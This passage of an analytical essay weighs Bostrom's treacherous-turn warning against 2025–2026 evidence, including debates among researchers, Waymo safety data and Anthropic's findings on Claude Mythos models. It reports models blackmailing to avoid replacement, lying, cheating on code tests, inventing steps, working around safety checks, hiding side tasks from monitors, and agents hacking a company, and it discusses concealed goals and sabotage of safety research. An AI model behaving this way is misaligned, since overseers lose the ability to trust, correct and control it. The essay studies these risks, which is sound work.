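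Barnett then predicted that over the next few years, as developers used ten to a thousand times more computing power, models would become much more agentic but stay about equally *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct them or shut them down. He saw no sharp point at which agency reaches the human level, and he expected AIs to stay corrigible even after they had clearly passed that level. Kokotajlo feared that the problems would stay mild while AIs were worse agents than humans and become severe just as they caught up, when it would be "too late or almost too late". He thought the methods of the time, which he summed up as prompting and imperfect training, would probably fail on much more agentic systems.

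Barnett and Kokotajlo discussed a bet but did not agree on one, understandably, since both expect roughly the same behaviour while AIs remain poor agents. Evidence from that period can therefore count against Barnett more easily than it can support him. When he asked how sharp the change would be, Kokotajlo had no ready answer, but he accepted that a long period of middling agency would raise the question of what people should expect to see during it. Models have since become far more agentic, so that question is no longer hypothetical.

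### Do weak systems tell us anything?

Some people go further than Kokotajlo and say that current AIs provide almost no relevant data. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, argued that the reasons for an AI to scheme exist whether or not any AI can act on them. A weak AI would conclude from these reasons that it should comply. A stronger one might conclude something different from the same reasons, so the compliance of weak AIs is not evidence either way.

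Another critic of Barnett said that current models almost certainly had no meaningful awareness of their situation and no stable preferences about the future. GPT-4's answers would be strong evidence of understanding if a person gave them, but GPT-4 produces them by a very different process. Barnett answered that it is basically fine to say that a system understands if it shows all the relevant behaviour.

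Nesov is right that if a schemer and an honest AI would both comply, we can't tell them apart by their compliance. But this argument covers only schemers, and it assumes they are competent enough to comply every time, which the sordid stumble puts in doubt. The other critic argued that GPT-4's good behaviour meant little because GPT-4 didn't know what it was. If so, good behaviour from models that do know should mean more, and by February 2026 Bostrom was saying that frontier models had begun to be aware of their situation. But a model that knows it is being tested may behave well only for that reason, a problem the old evidence didn't have.

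Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can learn something from weak systems, but argue that this won't be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they separate the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after. Researchers can test their methods only in the first period, and those methods have to work on the first real try in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't go and repair after launch.

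Some AI has to be the first that could succeed in taking over. But space probes often work, because engineers know how space differs from the ground and design for it. And if each AI is only slightly stronger than the one before, its predecessor's safety record should be about as relevant as a record can be.

Increasing capability in small steps, though, helps less against concealment than it appears to. In the earlier calculation, an AI cooperated when its chance of success was 19 per cent and made its attempt at 21 per cent, so a tiny increase in capability reversed its behaviour. At those odds, the attempt would still fail about four times in five, and people who survived it would have learned something. They would get no second try only if the AI waited until success was nearly certain, and to wait that long it would have to expect its position to keep improving.

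### Whether anyone can test the warning

This leaves Bostrom's defenders open to the charge that nothing could prove them wrong, since they can call an AI dangerous if it behaves badly and say it may be waiting if it behaves well. Barnett similarly complained that people can always say an AI that turns out to be safe was never the kind they were worried about. When Barnett offered his forecast, Kokotajlo asked whether it was "testable-prior-to-the-apocalypse" and said he suspected not.

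A warning can be true even if nobody can test it in advance. Optimists have the same difficulty, since nobody can confirm that very powerful AIs will behave well until such AIs exist. But pessimists do have to judge good and bad records by the same assumptions. In the table, where concealment nearly always works, a bad record would lower the probability of concealed goals from 0.10 to about 0.03, because it would point strongly to open misbehaviour. With the sordid stumble's figure of 0.3, a bad record would raise that probability to about 0.17, but a clean one would lower it to 0.05. A pessimist may use either set of numbers, but can't use the first when models behave well and switch to the second when one is caught lying.

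Researchers can also test parts of the warning separately. They can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether a second team, which doesn't know the goal, can find it. They can check whether ordinary training produces goals that extend beyond the task, and whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. If a model behaved equally well when it believed it could misbehave undetected, that would be much better evidence against concealment than passing another test that it recognised as a test.

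## What the trends of 2025 and 2026 show

In Bostrom's story, people first learn to trust AI from cars, because smarter cars have fewer accidents. That part has largely come true. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the newest peer-reviewed study, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, on the same types of road and in the same places. The taxis had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (probably between 87 and 99 per cent). They also had fewer serious-injury crashes overall, and were not significantly worse in any of the eleven types of crash.

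That study came from Waymo's own research programme, but an outside group has since reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 68 per cent fewer crashes over about 50 million miles. Companies have to report even trivial bumps, which human drivers seldom do, so the researchers read each report and counted only crashes for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. The institute's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives results by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

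These figures compare cars with human drivers, whereas Bostrom's trend compares smarter cars with less smart ones. Waymo's published totals allow a rough version of that comparison. In their first 71.1 million miles, its taxis had 34 crashes in which an airbag went off, or 0.48 per million miles. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles and had about 79 such crashes. The 200 million miles in between therefore had about 45, or 0.22 per million miles. The mix of cities changed in the meantime, and Waymo may have changed how it counts, so better software may not explain the whole drop.

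The trend Bostrom imagined for cars therefore seems to be real and is continuing, but it concerns only harm from mistakes. Nobody suspects Waymo's cars of having plans of their own, so their record has no bearing on concealment. The evidence also comes from only one company. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and its competitors don't, so outsiders can't work out how often the competitors' cars crash.

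### The case that smarter models are better aligned

Language models are a better test of Bostrom's warning, because they are general and some of them can reason about their own situation. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, argues that they have become much better aligned while becoming more capable. Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says he was nervous in early 2025, because companies had begun to use far more reinforcement learning and the first models trained this way behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on the tests that checked its code, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of these models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates, though Anthropic fixed most of this before release. Leike wrote an internal memo about his fears, which he now says "didn't age well".

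Leike relies mainly on *automated auditing*, in which one AI model, the auditor, tries to get a second to misbehave, and a third judges the transcript. The auditor is given a scenario to investigate, for example that the second model is a shopping assistant on the dark web, or will soon be shut down unless it harms people. By this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May. Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time. Leike was most impressed by how easily Anthropic could change its models' behaviour. Adding some training examples and adjusting rewards reduced blackmail and similar conduct to practically zero, where it has stayed.

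In early 2025, more capable models behaved worse, but this was not a treacherous turn. The models deceived people clumsily and got caught, as the "sordid stumble" predicts. Later, more capable models again behaved better. It is harder to know whether the new training removed the bad tendencies or only the forms of them that an auditor could find. Anthropic uses the audits to decide what to fix, so there is some risk that models get better at passing audits rather than becoming more trustworthy. Leike replies that other tests and users' impressions show the same improvement.

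Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the most serious confound. If newer models recognise tests more often, and behave well because they do, their scores will improve even if their conduct elsewhere doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that an older model recognises a test in 20 per cent of runs and a newer one in 60 per cent. Neither misbehaves when it recognises the test, and both misbehave in half of the remaining runs. The older model then misbehaves in 40 per cent of all runs and the newer one in 20 per cent, although they misbehave equally often when they don't recognise the test. Evaluation awareness could also raise the rate, since a model may be more likely to do something harmful when it treats the situation as a simulation. In that case, a falling rate would understate the improvement.

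Leike thinks evaluation awareness explains only a small part of the progress. While training Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made the model much more aware of being tested. If this awareness had been the main reason for its good behaviour, removing the data should have made its scores worse. Instead, the finished model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. This is good evidence, but it comes from one model whose training was changing in other ways too. Leike also says he can't speak for other companies' models.

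He also calls the present situation "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects alignment work to feel like raising the score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully rely on. He proposes building an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research while people can still check its work, then having it solve the harder problem. One reader objected that human scientists make different mistakes and correct one another, whereas many copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes.

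In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He calls the graphs fake because they show his intuitions rather than data. He says models are still sometimes dishonest, still exploit flawed rewards, and still give in to people who try to manipulate them. He rejects the idea that today's alignment is good enough for AI to take over the remaining alignment work, partly because companies will keep using models for increasingly important tasks in the meantime.

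Barak thinks AI has arguably passed the level at which human supervision alone could keep it safe, yet alignment is still improving. Most encouragingly, he sees no very significant scheming or collusion among models, so developers can use some models to monitor others. He adds that this could change. If models did begin to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard because of the situational awareness they already have.

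### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls the model the company's best-aligned so far "by a significant margin" on essentially every dimension it can measure, but also says the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company has released.

Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because they hire him for harder climbs and follow him to more remote places. Likewise, because Mythos Preview was so reliable, Anthropic's staff gave it more access than earlier models and checked on it less often. It could also do more with that access. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview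 Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, saying that a more capable model can do more harm if it fails. The comparison is good, except that a guide's clients choose to climb, while most people an AI might harm have no say in how anyone uses it.

Anthropic's system card, its technical report on the model, supports both halves of the claim. Behaviour related to deception fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. Inside the company, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's monitored outputs showed attempts to get around restrictions, and fewer than 1 in 500,000 showed clearly dishonest behaviour. But 1 in 500,000 would still mean 2,000 cases in a billion outputs, and Anthropic found that when the model did act recklessly, the consequences tended to be more dramatic than with weaker models. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving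 earlier versions of the model.

This is the clearest real example of rising stakes, though it rests on judgment because Anthropic did not measure total expected harm. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and warned that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably be riskier still. Safety work would therefore have to speed up to keep the risk low, even if models' behavior never got worse.

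The same documents contain some of the best evidence against concealment. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length, while earlier models had almost never succeeded. Like every other recent model, it also failed to keep a password secret reliably through long conversations. A model that can't do that is unlikely to be hiding a plan to take over the world. It could be failing on purpose, but Anthropic thinks that unlikely, because the model would have had to fail by a plausible amount without revealing its intent in its written reasoning.

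Anthropic also argues from its earlier models that its training methods probably don't tend to produce consistent bad goals. Those models were too poor at hiding things to conceal such goals from everyone who used them, and none came to light. This is close to the inference that Bostrom attacks, and Anthropic is suitably cautious about it. The company gave the argument less weight than in the past because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than earlier ones.

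The tests had other gaps. Anthropic spent 24 hours looking for serious misalignment before letting staff use the model freely, but missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in later use. In another exercise, one team trained a model to cause harm only under certain conditions. The usual audit, which had succeeded in every earlier exercise, failed to detect the problem, although Anthropic's separate monitoring did catch the harmful behaviour. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that researchers call such models "model organisms", after the fruit flies that biologists study. They are useful for testing audits because the people who trained them know what an audit should find, which is never true of an ordinary model.

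The model also showed evaluation awareness. Anthropic estimated from its internal activity that, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model considered whether it was being tested without saying so. When researchers suppressed the associated internal signals, the model became modestly more likely to comply with harmful requests, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This fits Leike's view that evaluation awareness improves the scores somewhat but doesn't explain most of the progress.

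Anthropic relies even more on the model's record in real work inside the company, which it regards as immune to the problem. This is only partly right, because a model that knows it is not in a test may still expect someone to catch it if it misbehaves. Bostrom's AI waits until it can succeed, so it would have no more reason to misbehave in ordinary monitored work than in a test. Anthropic accepts that a model could behave well for many months for this reason, but thinks its weaker models could not have done so without giving themselves away at some point.

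Alignment did not improve steadily in later models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, from June 2026, was slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview, though better aligned than most earlier Claude models. It then reported that Mythos 5.1 was better aligned than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. These small reversals look more like ordinary unevenness in training than a pivot point, but they show that greater capability does not automatically bring better alignment.

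Anthropic's findings mostly support Barnett's forecast that models would become much more agentic but stay about as corrigible. Mythos Preview worked more autonomously than any earlier Claude model, yet its behaviour on self-preservation and power-seeking kept improving. But Anthropic also caught Mythos 5.1, on rare occasions, working around its safety checks. This means the model sometimes treats a limit as an obstacle, though working around a check is not the same as resisting shutdown.

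### Why the record does not reassure everyone

Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, accepts much of the good news but still expects alignment to become substantially harder. Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". He thinks choosing between the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection and those of an average person would be a close call.

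He believes developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, in which they can still check a model's work and easily recognize a bad character when a model takes one on. He finds it worrying that today's misalignment is so blatant, because he expects more capable models to misbehave less obviously. He is also concerned about training on long tasks that reward a model for gaining resources or protecting itself. A model that learned these goals might pretend to be aligned so that training would not change it. Rewarding good results would then no longer correct its goals, because it would already be producing good results.

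One critic replied that developers can fail many times and learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge falls, and that each aligned model can help supervise a successor only slightly smarter than itself. Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope. But he pointed out that if people used a misaligned model to design the next one, it could quietly sabotage their safety research and pass on its own goals without having to take over the world itself. This kind of concealment needs much less power than the kind Bostrom describes, though it still takes a good deal of skill. Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from each of his scenarios below 50 per cent.

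They also disagreed about whether the successor would be only slightly smarter. Hubinger argued that progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. Another commenter, who had helped to build an index of AI capabilities, replied that scores on the index were rising in a straight line. Whether the gap is growing depends on which scale you use, and neither scale measures how much harder the next model will be to supervise. The unusually large jump to Mythos Preview gives Hubinger's view some support.

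Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputes the starting point. He argued in April 2026 that current models are already misaligned, and Anthropic's own findings give that view some support. An early version of Mythos Preview sometimes invented steps it had not carried out or submitted proofs it had identified as wrong, and its competence made this harder to spot. This behavior isn't plotting, but it would matter a great deal if the model were doing safety research that few people had time to check.

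The most pessimistic reading of the record comes from Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on AI for more than fifteen years when he published *Personal Statement on AI Risk* in September 2026. Wright (2026), *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*, confirms that he wrote it. Selsam argues that AI models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to study how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. He predicts that developers will invent measures of alignment, that scores will rise like those on every other benchmark, and that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not."

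His argument for danger has two premises. The first is that models develop unintended goals in training and often do extreme things to achieve them. The second is that the power to overcome humanity would give them many new ways to do so. To support the first, he cites the groups of AI agents that had recently gone out of control. Some of these agents sacrificed themselves for the group, which nobody would have predicted from the rewards they had received in training. He says that fixing those rewards might prevent the same attack, but developers still would not get exactly what they train for.

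If Selsam is right, we should expect test results to keep improving whether or not models are safe. This makes his warning, like Bostrom's, hard to test. He partly avoids the difficulty by relying on existing evidence, and says today's models may be the last whose good behaviour we can trust. But if today's evidence is still fairly trustworthy, both Leike's improvements and the runaway agents count. Researchers also have methods that don't depend on fooling the model, such as suppressing its awareness of a test. Selsam's warning would be much stronger if models behaved far worse when researchers did this, but in Mythos Preview the effect was modest.

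### The second half of 2026

By November, some people who had followed the field closely thought the reversal might be near. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the main method of training language models on human feedback, had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano called the previous three to six months "extremely alarming" and said the field had seen roughly what one might expect shortly before something really bad. He discussed an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also suggested that AI might try to take over within three years.

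Wright reports that Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher who announced in September that he had left Google DeepMind, saw the Hugging Face incident as a preview of how a misaligned superintelligence might escape control. But the incident is a poor example of concealment, because an AI that was waiting until it could win would hardly have attacked a company while people could still notice and respond. In the *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, Selsam grants that basic precautions could have prevented the recent attacks by groups of agents. If he is also right that those agents acted on tendencies nobody had meant to train, the attacks are closer to examples of discovery. They are also relevant to rising stakes, since weaker agents with the same tendencies could not have hacked anybody.

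It is still uncertain whether early failures like these make people more careful. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown among the leading AI companies. Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis publicly supported him. But according to Wright, the US and Chinese governments rejected the warnings. This only partly matches Bostrom's story, in which the developers themselves see no reason to stop.
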